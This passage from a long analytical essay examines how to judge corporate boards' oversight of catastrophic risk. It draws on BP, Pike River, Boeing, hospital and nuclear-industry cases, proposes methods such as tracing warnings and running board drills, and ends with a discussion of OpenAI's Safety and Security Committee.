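But he was checking progress against ten recommendations that he had helped to write. A monitor in that position knows what the recommendations were meant to achieve, but is not well placed to notice a danger that the panel overlooked. Such a monitor may also see progress more readily than someone with no stake in the panel's advice.

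In his second annual report, published in March 2009, Wilson found that BP was making good progress. He wrote that its leaders were sending valuable messages about process safety and that its safety audits had become comprehensive. He wanted more attention to a few matters, including excessive overtime for a small percentage of workers and the quality of accident investigations.

OSHA was much more critical. In October 2009 it proposed fining BP $87 million, then the largest penalty in its history. It said BP had failed to correct hazards at Texas City as promised in the 2005 settlement, and it alleged 439 new wilful violations. BP contested the fines, but in August 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million over the uncorrected hazards. OSHA's findings do not prove Wilson wrong, because BP may have been making good progress across five refineries while one of them still had serious problems. But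 they show that "good progress" reveals little about how safe a refinery has become. In its published report, the safety committee mentioned only that it had heard about significant compliance issues involving OSHA and other regulators.

### What BP's board published in March 2010

At the end of its report, the safety committee said it received enough information to provide "overall assurance of the management's commitment" to world-class levels of safe operation. This concerned the managers' commitment, but a shareholder could easily read it as assurance that BP was safe. Managers can be sincerely committed to safety while running a dangerous operation. The statement was also broad, referring to the scale and diversity of the whole company.

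The board's own evaluation appears a few pages earlier in the same filing. An outside firm, Boardroom Review, interviewed every director and the board's advisers, then watched the board and each of its committees meet. It reported in January 2010 that the board's strengths included its "open and transparent culture" and the executives' focus on operations and performance.

The evaluation found that directors were looking for ways to improve their discussions of risk, and that they wanted more training on it and more in-depth sessions on BP's business. These requests were sensible, but they gave a reader no sign that the directors might be missing something serious. The evaluation also found that the safety committee's tasks "remained appropriate".

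BP published all this before its second disaster, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. An outsider judging the board in March 2010 had more evidence than most companies could have offered: a favourable external review, an independent expert's finding of good progress and a statement of assurance from a safety committee that met seven times a year.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, 46 days after BP filed the report, gas from its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP was leasing from Transocean, and exploded. The explosion killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Managers from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without anyone missing a day's work because of an injury.

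The inquiries that followed focused much more on managers than on directors. BP's internal investigation, published that September, made eight main findings about the well, the crew's decisions and the equipment, and did not assess the board. The presidential commission on the spill, which reported in January 2011, blamed management failures at BP, Transocean and the contractor Halliburton. It called BP's safety lapses "chronic" and thought the company had concentrated on personal safety and given too little attention to process safety. The Baker Panel had reached a similar conclusion four years earlier.

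The CSB also investigated this disaster, and in 2012 its staff concluded that BP, Transocean, industry bodies and offshore regulators had not effectively learned from Texas City how to measure the risk of a major accident. Shareholders sued BP's directors in Texas, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2011, ruling that it belonged in an English court. No court therefore used the board's minutes to assess the directors' oversight, as judges had begun to do with Delaware companies.

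Defenders of the independent expert can reply that his job was to examine five American refineries. He had no special knowledge of deepwater drilling, and BP's drilling business had different managers. The well blowout does not show that his favourable report on the refineries was wrong.

This defence works for Wilson but is weak for the safety committee, which was responsible for non-financial risks throughout BP. The committee described Wilson as its main source of outside advice that year, yet its statement of assurance covered the whole company. Its written account of 2009 mentions refineries, tankers, a helicopter crash, pandemic planning and BP's social responsibility work in Azerbaijan, but not drilling or the control of wells. BP took directors to a refinery and a petrol station in California that year, and the incoming chairman did visit an oil platform in the Gulf as part of his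 induction.

The committee may have discussed drilling without reporting it, since it received company-wide safety data and the head of exploration and production attended some meetings. Its four part-time directors could not have known about a crew's decisions at one well, but they could have asked who outside the drilling business was checking its most important safety equipment, as Wilson was doing for the refineries. The Baker Panel had given them a model for such checks, but they seem to have used it only for the refineries, where the previous explosion had happened.

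Later that year, BP appointed Bowman, the retired admiral from the Baker Panel, to its board and its safety committee.

### Pike River

At BP, investigators could only partly reconstruct what directors had asked. New Zealand's Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy learned more because directors and managers gave evidence, which it could compare with the mine's records.

Methane exploded in the Pike River mine on 19 November 2010 and killed 29 men. In its 2012 report, the commission counted 21 reports of methane at explosive levels in the 48 days before the disaster, and 27 of lower but potentially dangerous levels. The company was short of money and under pressure to start producing large amounts of coal.

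Pike River's directors received regular safety statistics, but these mostly covered injuries and the resulting lost working time. The commission considered such figures little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe. It found no sign that the directors had received evidence that the mine's ventilation and gas monitoring worked. The board's health, safety and environment committee had not met for 13 months.

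Pike River's directors asked about gas at a board meeting four days before the explosion, and heard that methane was more of a daily nuisance than a serious problem. A manager could honestly give that answer, because people who deal with a danger every day often stop noticing it. If a director had asked how many times methane had reached an explosive level that month, the manager would have had to give a number, and it would have been alarming.

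The commission concluded that the board had not checked whether the safety systems worked, and had assumed that managers would tell it about major problems. New Zealand later turned part of this criticism into law. Since 2016, directors have had a personal duty to take reasonable steps to verify that their company has proper safety resources and processes and uses them.

This is one of the more convincing inquiry findings about a board because it depends less than most on what the directors should have foreseen. Methane has killed coal miners for centuries, and the board of a company with one mine had few other dangers of that size to consider. BP's directors, by contrast, had to divide their attention among refineries, tankers, pipelines and wells in dozens of countries.

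### The Boeing ruling

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Shareholders used their right to inspect Boeing's records and received more than 630,000 pages. They then sued the directors in Delaware, alleging that they had breached their Caremark duty to monitor the company.

In September 2021, the judge in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Morgan Zurn, allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed. According to the complaint, no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not regularly discuss safety, and managers had no set procedure for reporting safety problems to it. The board's first meeting about the first crash was an optional telephone call.

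Much of this depended on what was missing from the records. Zurn reasoned that Boeing would have handed over any minutes or papers that helped its directors, so if the documents showed no regular discussion of safety, she could infer that there had been none.

She was deciding only whether the case should go ahead. At that stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the shareholders' factual claims are true and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. Boeing's directors had not yet given evidence, and the case never went to trial because the parties settled two months later for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. She therefore found that the records supported a plausible claim of neglect, but did not decide whether the directors had neglected safety.

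Inferring weak oversight from missing records is still reasonable, because minutes that barely mention safety for years are a bad sign even when a board keeps them brief. The method works best on a board that did almost nothing. BP's board would probably have passed the same test in March 2010, because it had a safety committee, regular reports and an expert who attended most of the committee's meetings.

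### What people know afterwards

Members of an inquiry know the outcome, which exposes them to hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured its effect on judgments of negligence. They gave two groups the same evidence about whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. One group had to decide in advance, and 24% thought the city should pay. The other group learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57% judged the city negligent. Warning some participants about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

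Some change of opinion after a disaster is reasonable, because the disaster is evidence that the danger was greater than people had thought. But one flood should not much change an estimate based on good records of past floods, so most of the 33-percentage-point gap is probably bias.

Baker and colleagues acknowledged that they were reading the safety committee's reports with "20/20 hindsight". The table above has the same problem, since it picks out a few warnings from five years of reports on a huge company. In 2002, BP recorded 540 major or high-potential incidents involving equipment or containment failures. A director who read about all of them would have had trouble predicting which refinery would have an explosion.

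Facts that people recorded at the time are safer to rely on because they were written down without hindsight. People wrote that BP's sites tolerated rule-breaking, and logged explosive levels of methane at Pike River. Hindsight has more influence when an inquiry decides that a reasonable director would have noticed the warning and acted on it.

### Companies that did not have a disaster

Another weakness of inquiries is that they study only companies that failed, so they cannot show how many successful companies had the same faults.

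Inquiries that study only failed companies, however thoroughly, cannot show whether a board's practices help predict disasters. Suppose that ten companies had disasters and 100 similar companies did not, and that inquiries found nine of the ten failed boards had relied on injury rates. If 90 of the other 100 boards relied on them too, then 9 of the 99 boards that relied on injury rates had a disaster (9%), as did 1 of the 11 that did not (also 9%). Relying on injury rates would then be useless for predicting which company will have a disaster. If only 30 of the other boards had relied on them, the figures would be 23% and about 1%, and the same finding would be very useful for prediction.

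The Baker Panel's most famous finding was that BP used injury rates to measure process safety. The panel noted that other companies did the same, and the CSB later described the practice as typical of the industry. Relying on injury rates may have been a bad way to oversee a refinery, and there are good engineering reasons to stop doing it, but an investor could not have used it to identify BP as the company most likely to have a disaster. Similarly, optimism and weak challenge may have been just as common on the boards of companies that survived as on Carillion's.

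The panel compared all five refineries and found serious weaknesses at every one, although only Texas City had suffered such a disaster. Workers at Cherry Point, in Washington state, had a very open and trusting relationship with managers, while those at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not. This suggests that culture varied a great deal under the same board. But the comparison cannot show whether BP's board was worse than those of other oil companies. The panel met other companies to discuss process safety but made no findings about them, and its survey was new, so it had no results from elsewhere to compare with BP's.

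### How an inquiry could be fairer

An inquiry could collect board papers from the company that had the disaster and from similar companies that did not. A government with legal powers over a whole industry could require this, much as Australia's securities regulator obtained papers from seven financial companies. For each disaster, the inquiry might choose four companies of similar size with similar hazards and collect each one's papers from the same two years.

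The inquiry could then ask experts who had not followed the disaster to rate the five boards without knowing which company had failed. Staff would have to remove names, places and anything written after the accident. Disguising a company as recognisable as Boeing would be difficult, and some experts would pick out the failed board because they recognised the company, not because they judged its oversight to be poor. The inquiry should ask the experts afterwards whether they had recognised any of the companies, and discard the ratings of those who had.

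Such a test could produce useful evidence from only a few disasters. An expert guessing at random would pick the failed company from a group of five one time in five, and would be right about three disasters out of three one time in 125. Three correct choices would therefore be decent evidence that board papers contain real signs of danger, though it would take many more cases to establish how strong those signs are. If the experts did no better than chance, inquiries should be much more cautious about claiming that a board's failings were obvious.

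Inquiries could also publish how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. An inquiry that quotes one alarming audit should state how many other audits that year were equally alarming and what happened at those sites. Readers could then judge whether the directors ignored a rare warning or missed one among several hundred.

Inquiries often claim, after studying only one board, that a better board would have prevented the accident. Comparisons with other companies would help test that claim, but they would not explain why the tower overfilled or why nobody repaired the level gauge. Engineers would still need an ordinary investigation to answer those questions.

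## Nuclear power and the problem of judging oversight when accidents are rare

Investigators of a disaster study one failed board closely and can only guess how many other boards had the same faults. Researchers who study hospitals have more evidence, because there are thousands of hospital boards and patients die every week. If 10% of heart attack patients die at one hospital and 13% at another, and each treats 1,000 of them a year, the worse hospital will have more deaths in about 98 years out of 100. The differences also tend to last. Salehnejad, Ali and Proudlove (2022), in *The impact of management practices on relative patient mortality*, followed death rates at England's general acute hospital trusts for five years and found that high and low performers mostly stayed that way.

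### What hospital boards do and how patients fare

In *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, Jha and Epstein (2010) asked the chairs of American nonprofit hospitals what their boards did about clinical quality, then compared the answers with the hospitals' scores on 19 recommended practices for treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The scores measured whether patients got the right care, not how many died. HealthLeaders Media's *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern* (2009) reports that the researchers drew 1,000 hospitals from a list of 3,410, taking extra from the top and bottom tenths. They received 722 replies.

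*The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (Parand, Dopson and colleagues, 2014) reports that 60% of chairs at the best-scoring hospitals said clinical quality counted when the board judged the chief executive, compared with 30% at the worst-scoring hospitals. Boards of the best-scoring hospitals were also more likely to discuss quality at every meeting, spend at least a fifth of their time on it and have a committee for it.

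Chairs at more than half of the low-scoring hospitals thought their hospital was above average, according to The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* (2015). Many chairs evidently did not know about the bad scores, which eases the worry that knowing led them to give gloomier answers about the board. Not knowing was itself a failure of oversight, since the scores were public.

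Causation is harder to establish, since an excellent chief executive might both run a good hospital and insist on showing the board its infection rates. Jha and Epstein said they could not confirm a causal link. A follow-up survey in England, which 132 of 171 chairs answered, found that boards there spent more time on quality than American ones. However, Relias Media's *Revolution time for your boards* reports that the link between their engagement and their hospitals' performance was generally weaker.

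Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) studied how managers connect a board's work to patient care in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*. They surveyed hospitals in the US and England. Morse, in *Hospital boards that pay closer attention to quality run better hospitals*, gives the number as 103. The researchers scored boards on measures such as how often quality came up and whether it affected the chief executive's pay, and scored managers from 1 to 5 on running operations, monitoring results and setting targets. Hospitals with better boards also had better managers, and those with better managers gave better care.

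The second link was modest. Management scores averaged 2.98 at hospitals whose boards scored above the median and 2.70 at the others, and a board score one standard deviation higher went with a management score about 0.3 standard deviations higher. If that figure is treated as a plain correlation, the hospital with the better board would have the better managers in about 60% of randomly chosen pairs. Relias Media wrote that the board's effect had been "proven and quantified", which greatly overstates the finding. A third of the hospitals with above-median managers were teaching hospitals, compared with a seventh of the rest, so prestige or money might explain both good boards and good managers.

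Observing a board may also lead to a different assessment from surveying it. Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues (2017), in *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?*, observed 60 hours of meetings at 15 English health organisations and read the meeting papers. They found that the time a full board spent on quality improvement was a poor guide to how seriously it took the subject. The stronger boards left detailed scrutiny to a committee they trusted, while one of the weakest discussed everything at the full board because its quality committee had repeatedly failed to get enough members together.

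The evidence on board oversight is thin even in hospitals, which are about as favourable a place to study it as any. *Hospital board oversight of quality and patient safety* (Millar, Mannion and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 122 papers, found that most of the empirical work consisted of one-off surveys, and called the field "relatively inchoate".

### Three hundred years without a catastrophe

Researchers who wanted to repeat these studies on catastrophic risk would have almost no outcomes to count. Suppose an investor thinks a company's board is equally likely to be good or bad. The company has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year with a good board and a 1% chance with a bad one. It then goes ten years without a catastrophe.

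The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, with a good board, and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, with a bad one. A safe decade therefore raises the investor's estimate of the probability that the board is good from 50% to only 99.0/(99.0 + 90.4), or about 52%. A catastrophe in the first year would have cut it to 9%, but that evidence would have come too late to prevent the accident.

The same arithmetic gives the number of years without an accident needed to rule out a bad board. For the investor to be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 1%, the period must be long enough that a company with a 1% risk would have less than a 5% chance of getting through it without an accident. This takes 299 years, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. OpenAI, founded in 2015, would reach that point in 2314. The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, but AI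 companies keep releasing more capable models, and a year without an accident with one model is poor evidence about the next.

Pooling companies' records helps less than it seems to. The US has 95 reactors in its regulator's oversight programme, so the fleet accumulates 300 reactor-years in a little over three years. But a 1% annual risk per reactor would mean roughly one accident a year nationwide, which nobody would tolerate. The regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 reactor-years, and showing that the fleet meets it would take about 30,000 reactor-years without such damage, or 315 years at the fleet's present size. The result would also describe only the average reactor, so an operator could have two dangerous ones without noticeably changing it.

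### How nuclear companies review each other

The nuclear industry therefore had to find ways of judging operators without waiting for accidents. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect members' plants. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), formed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, does similar work worldwide.

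The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. A full peer review by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) brings about 18 to 25 experts to a plant. They examine maintenance, engineering, training and fire protection, among other things, and watch crews handle simulated emergencies. A smaller INPO team visits between full reviews, at the two-year mark. In 2025 INPO expected member companies to lend it about 650 people for short assignments, so a plant's reviewers include people who do the same job elsewhere and know where to look for problems.

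After a review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the plant gets an overall score from 1 to 5, and the review team tells the company's chief executive the result in person. Reviewers also pass on hunches they cannot yet support with evidence. INPO's department managers forecast how each area of the plant will perform over the next six months. Checking those forecasts against later performance would be very close to the test of predictive validity that most board assessments lack. INPO presumably has enough data to do this, but outsiders do not, because INPO keeps plants' results private.

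INPO also reviews each company's head office every six years, with a follow-up about halfway through. The usual topics include how the company manages risk, whether it supports major plant modifications, and how well corporate staff and independent groups oversee the plants. INPO's head of industry strategy, Jeff Place, said in an interview that the NRC does not typically assess corporate performance (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

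These topics are close to the work of a board, but INPO mostly informs directors rather than assessing them. When invited, it briefs a company's board on the company's plants, and it teaches directors in a course at Emory University's business school. If a chief executive will not fix a serious problem, INPO can go to the board, and if that fails, it can suspend the company's membership. Its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) applied to everyone "from the board of directors to the individual contributor", but including directors in a set of principles does not amount to scoring their performance.

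Members must keep INPO's reports confidential and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits, but Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, receives the evaluation reports. It looks for problems that could affect whether it will insure a member, and the results also affect premiums. Ignoring a bad review can therefore cost a company money, even though the public never hears about the review. Insurance would put less pressure on boards to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the damage could far exceed any policy and insurers would have no past claims to help them set a price.

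The public ratings make it hard to tell most plants apart. The NRC put 90 of the 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Those ratings may be correct, since the category shows which reactors need no extra inspections. Place said that just under 70% of INPO's stations, some of them outside the US, were in its least-supervised category, so INPO seems to draw finer distinctions than the NRC publishes.

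INPO also counts less serious events that could lead to worse ones, much as BP's managers had promised to track leaks and overdue inspections. It aims to halve the number of these events by 2030. In its chapter for the NRC, completed in August 2025, it admitted that this was "proving to be challenging". Five months later, Place said the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements could be true if the early targets were easy, but an outsider would need the figures to check.

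The reviewers' independence is also open to question, since chief executives of the member companies dominate INPO's board. The blogger Devanney argues that the big utilities control INPO in practice and that it has no competitors. INPO replies that its members want strict reviews because an accident at any plant would hurt every other operator. This is fairly convincing when the other members can see that a company is weak, but less convincing when they all share the same bad habit.

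### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressurised water.

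There had been signs for years. From 1999, rust particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors in the reactor building so quickly that staff had to keep replacing them. Photographs from an inspection in 2000 showed reddish deposits on the lid. In late 2001 the NRC wanted vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but the operator, FirstEnergy, persuaded it to wait until February. The company later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections and agreed to pay $28 million.

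The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. The mistaken rating therefore reduced the scrutiny that could have corrected it. INPO's teams also visited the plant regularly, but the corrosion continued. INPO's scores are confidential, so the public cannot compare its judgement with the NRC's.

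The peer system deserves some credit for the discovery. FirstEnergy was inspecting the nozzles because the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found serious cracks in similar ones a year earlier, and the industry and the NRC had spread the news. According to the NRC's report, INPO started a programme of special visits in 2003 to look for this kind of leakage and corrosion. The visits were sensible, though by then the danger was well known.

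The regulator's rating would have reassured a FirstEnergy director who relied on it before 2002. A director might have learned something by asking why the plant was using so many filters, but would have needed a lot of luck to think of that question. An assessor could instead start with the heavy filter use and find out who had known about it and how far up the company it had been reported.

### The tsunami estimate at Tokyo Electric

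In 2002, Tokyo Electric, Japan's largest power company, admitted that it had falsified safety records at its nuclear plants for years. Its chairman and president resigned, and their successors promised reform.

In 2008 the company's engineers used a government earthquake assessment to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The buildings housing four of the six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. That July, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask a society of civil engineers to study the question further before the company built any new defences. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of roughly the estimated height flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

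Muto had joined the board a month before his decision, so the engineers' warning reached a director within months. At GM, the warning about the ignition switch did not reach a director in ten years. Tokyo Electric would have done well in an evaluation that checked only whether bad news reached the board. Such an evaluation would have missed that Muto was an executive judging a proposal from his own division, and that most of the other directors were executives too.

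It is also debatable whether he acted on the warning. Commissioning a study is a reasonable response to an uncertain forecast, but companies also commission studies to avoid spending money. A stricter assessor would ask whether the company protected the plant in the meantime, for example by waterproofing the rooms that held electrical equipment. Japanese judges have disagreed about how much the executives should have done. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2025.

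Before the Fukushima disaster, reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) focused on how well people ran a plant and largely ignored whether its design could withstand an extreme natural event. A review team could have truthfully reported that Fukushima's crews were competent without assessing that risk. WANO has since added design and severe accidents to its reviews, and it now requires all members to have their head offices reviewed.

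### Following warnings through the company

There were warnings at both Davis-Besse and Fukushima years before there was any accident to count. An assessor can use warnings in place of outcomes, because a company with no catastrophes may still have dozens of serious warnings a year.

The assessor would start below board level, collecting incident reports, staff complaints, failed tests and audit findings, and would choose the serious ones by a rule fixed in advance. For each, the assessor would find out when it reached a director, how much its wording had been softened by then, what the directors decided and whether anything changed afterwards. A warning that never reached the board would count as one that the board failed to act on. This is harsh on directors who knew nothing about it, but making sure that serious warnings reach them is part of their job. AI companies already have warnings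 to trace, including several at OpenAI.

Even a few cases can be informative. Suppose good boards act on 80% of serious warnings and bad ones on 40%, and an investor again starts with even odds that a board is good. In a random sample of five warnings, a good board has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of having acted on all five, compared with 1% (0.4⁵) for a bad board.

| Warnings acted on, out of five | Chance with a good board | Chance with a bad board | New estimate that the board is good |
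| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 33% | 1% | 97% |
| 4 | 41% | 8% | 84% |
| 3 | 20% | 23% | 47% |
| 2 | 5% | 35% | 13% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.7% | 34% | 2% |

A perfect score on five warnings can therefore raise the estimate from 50% to 97%, whereas ten years without a catastrophe raised it only to 52%. Requiring a perfect score to pass would still be a mistake, because two-thirds of good boards would fail.

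### How five out of five loses its value

The calculation depends on who picks the warnings. In a company with 50 serious warnings, even a bad board would act on about 20, and managers could hand over five of those. If they always do this, good and bad boards both score five out of five, and the estimated chance that the board is good stays at 50%. Even if there is a one-in-five chance that managers chose the cases, and that chance is the same for good and bad boards, a perfect score raises the estimate to only 69%.

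This can happen even when managers are honest. An assessor who asks for "examples of safety issues the board has dealt with" has excluded the ones the board ignored. Even a random sample from the company's incident database would miss warnings that nobody entered, as at GM. The assessor would have to ask engineers and former employees what was missing.

The five cases also have to be separate. If they all concern delays to the same test, and the directors dealt with them in one afternoon, they count as one case and the estimate rises to only 67%. If there is an even chance that the five share one outcome in this way, the estimate rises to 73%. An assessor should therefore take warnings from different years and teams, particularly in a young AI company, where one energetic head of safety might be responsible for every success and then leave.

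The estimate also depends on the assumed rates, which nobody has measured. If bad boards act on 70% of warnings instead of 40%, a perfect score raises the estimate to just 66%. The result could also depend heavily on whether an assessor counts a request for further study as action, as the Tokyo Electric case shows. Two people should code each case separately and publish how often they disagreed.

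### Decisions that cost the company money

Some board actions are much harder to fake than others. Any board can easily ask for another report, but delaying a profitable product for safety reasons loses revenue and annoys the chief executive. If 30% of good boards and 3% of bad ones delay a product for this reason in a given year, one genuine example raises the probability that a board is good from 50% to 91%.

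Finding no example of the board intervening lowers the probability that it is a good board only to 42%, because most good boards would not have needed to intervene that year. Managers who expect a veto may also drop a plan before the directors see it, as the study of Israeli minutes suggested. The assessor could look for abandoned drafts and ask managers why they changed their minds. Managers will be tempted to credit the directors, so emails from the time would be better evidence than interviews.

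### Drills and planted reports

Nuclear operators spend a lot of time practising for accidents that few of them will ever see. INPO's reviewers watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies, but its head office reviews do not usually include a drill for directors.

A drill for an AI company's board might begin with a call on a Friday evening. A model due for release on Monday has failed a safety test, the chief executive thinks the test is faulty, and a competitor has just launched a similar product. Observers would record how quickly the directors met, whether they knew who had the power to stop the release, and whether anyone spoke to the testers without the chief executive present. Confusion on these points would be strong evidence of weak oversight. A firm decision to stop the release would be much weaker evidence of good oversight, because delaying an imaginary product has no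 real consequences.

Planted reports avoid some of this play-acting. With the agreement of one or two directors, an assessor would give a junior employee a realistic but invented test result and see whether it reached the board. If good companies deliver 90% of such reports to the board within a month and bad ones deliver 50%, one delivered report raises the probability that a company is good from 50% to 64%, while one lost report lowers it to 17%. The method is therefore better at detecting a broken reporting line than at confirming a sound one.

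The exercise is also risky. Staff might waste days on an invented problem, or dismiss the next real warning as a test. A listed company could mislead investors if someone acted on the false result. The assessor would need a way to stop the exercise at once, and should tell everyone involved soon afterwards. It would be safer to tag a real but minor problem and follow its progress, although minor problems may take a different route from alarming ones. Neither approach tests how the directors would respond to the news.

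Public reporting on such exercises need not reveal every weakness. US law requires the NRC to tell Congress each year how nuclear plants performed in its security evaluations, which include mock attacks, and what they corrected. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* has a classified version and a public one. An AI company could similarly give regulators the details of its drills and tell the public how many it held and how many reports went missing.

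Hospitals would be a good place to test these methods. Researchers could trace warnings through 100 hospitals, score the boards, and check whether patients did better where directors had acted on more of the warnings. The results might not carry over perfectly to reactors or AI models, but they would replace the assumed 80% and 40% with measured figures, and the study would take a few years instead of 300.

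## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit laboratory. Its Safety and Security Committee is a small group of directors who can delay or stop the release of an AI model. Nobody outside the company has traced its warnings all the way up to its directors, but an unusual amount of evidence about its board is public, including sworn testimony, commitments to two state attorneys general and a dated account of a serious incident.

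### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board of six directors controlled OpenAI, including its for-profit subsidiary. On 17 November four of them removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying without further detail that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

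The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the old board's removal of Altman. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings but no full report. According to the summary, trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, and concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had acted without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

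Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave a different account in a podcast interview that May, saying Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Both accounts could be true if the directors were not worried about any particular product but no longer believed what Altman told them. That would still be a serious problem for safety oversight. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the evidence WilmerHale collected. The two directors who supervised the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, which gave them some interest in a finding that let the company move on.

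The old board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, but the decision lasted less than a week. Blue Bell's directors also reversed themselves when their chief executive threatened to resign. A committee with the power to delay a model could face the same pressure if executives, employees and investors all wanted to launch it.

### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Its first members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, so six of the nine worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Altman was therefore helping to review processes he was responsible for as chief executive.

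That September the committee became independent of management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named as its chair Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. Executives would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. The wording left unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

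### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, so that it could raise money more easily. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter's oversight was a key part of the deal.

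The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, counts 20 commitments. These are the most important for oversight:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It oversees how the company develops and releases models, and can require it to reduce a risk, including by halting a release.
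- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may observe all its meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The company must report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress towards the mission.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements still strengthened its position, because OpenAI can quietly rewrite a web page but would take a legal risk by breaking a promise to an attorney general.

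The limits of the committee's powers remain unclear. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company complies with AI safety laws. Under it, managers present important changes to the committee "for oversight". In 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve its safety framework for model launches. The two frameworks are different documents, and the committee may have more say than the newer wording suggests, but hearing about a policy gives it less power than approving one.

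### Who sits on it now

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. He can observe meetings of the company's board but cannot vote.

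The announcement did not list the other members. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were still directors that month, so the committee has five members if all three are still on it.

Christiano's arrival gives the committee a second specialist who can question technical evidence without relying on an executive to explain it. American investigators wanted BP to make a similar appointment after the Texas City explosion. Christiano is also unusually frank for a new director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

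D'Angelo's vote to remove Altman in 2023 is better evidence of independence than most directors can offer. But Quora is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain, and *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year since the restructuring, notes that he owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. A long safety delay could hurt businesses in which he has a personal stake. These ties do not show that he has ever put those interests first.

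### Two requests for a delay

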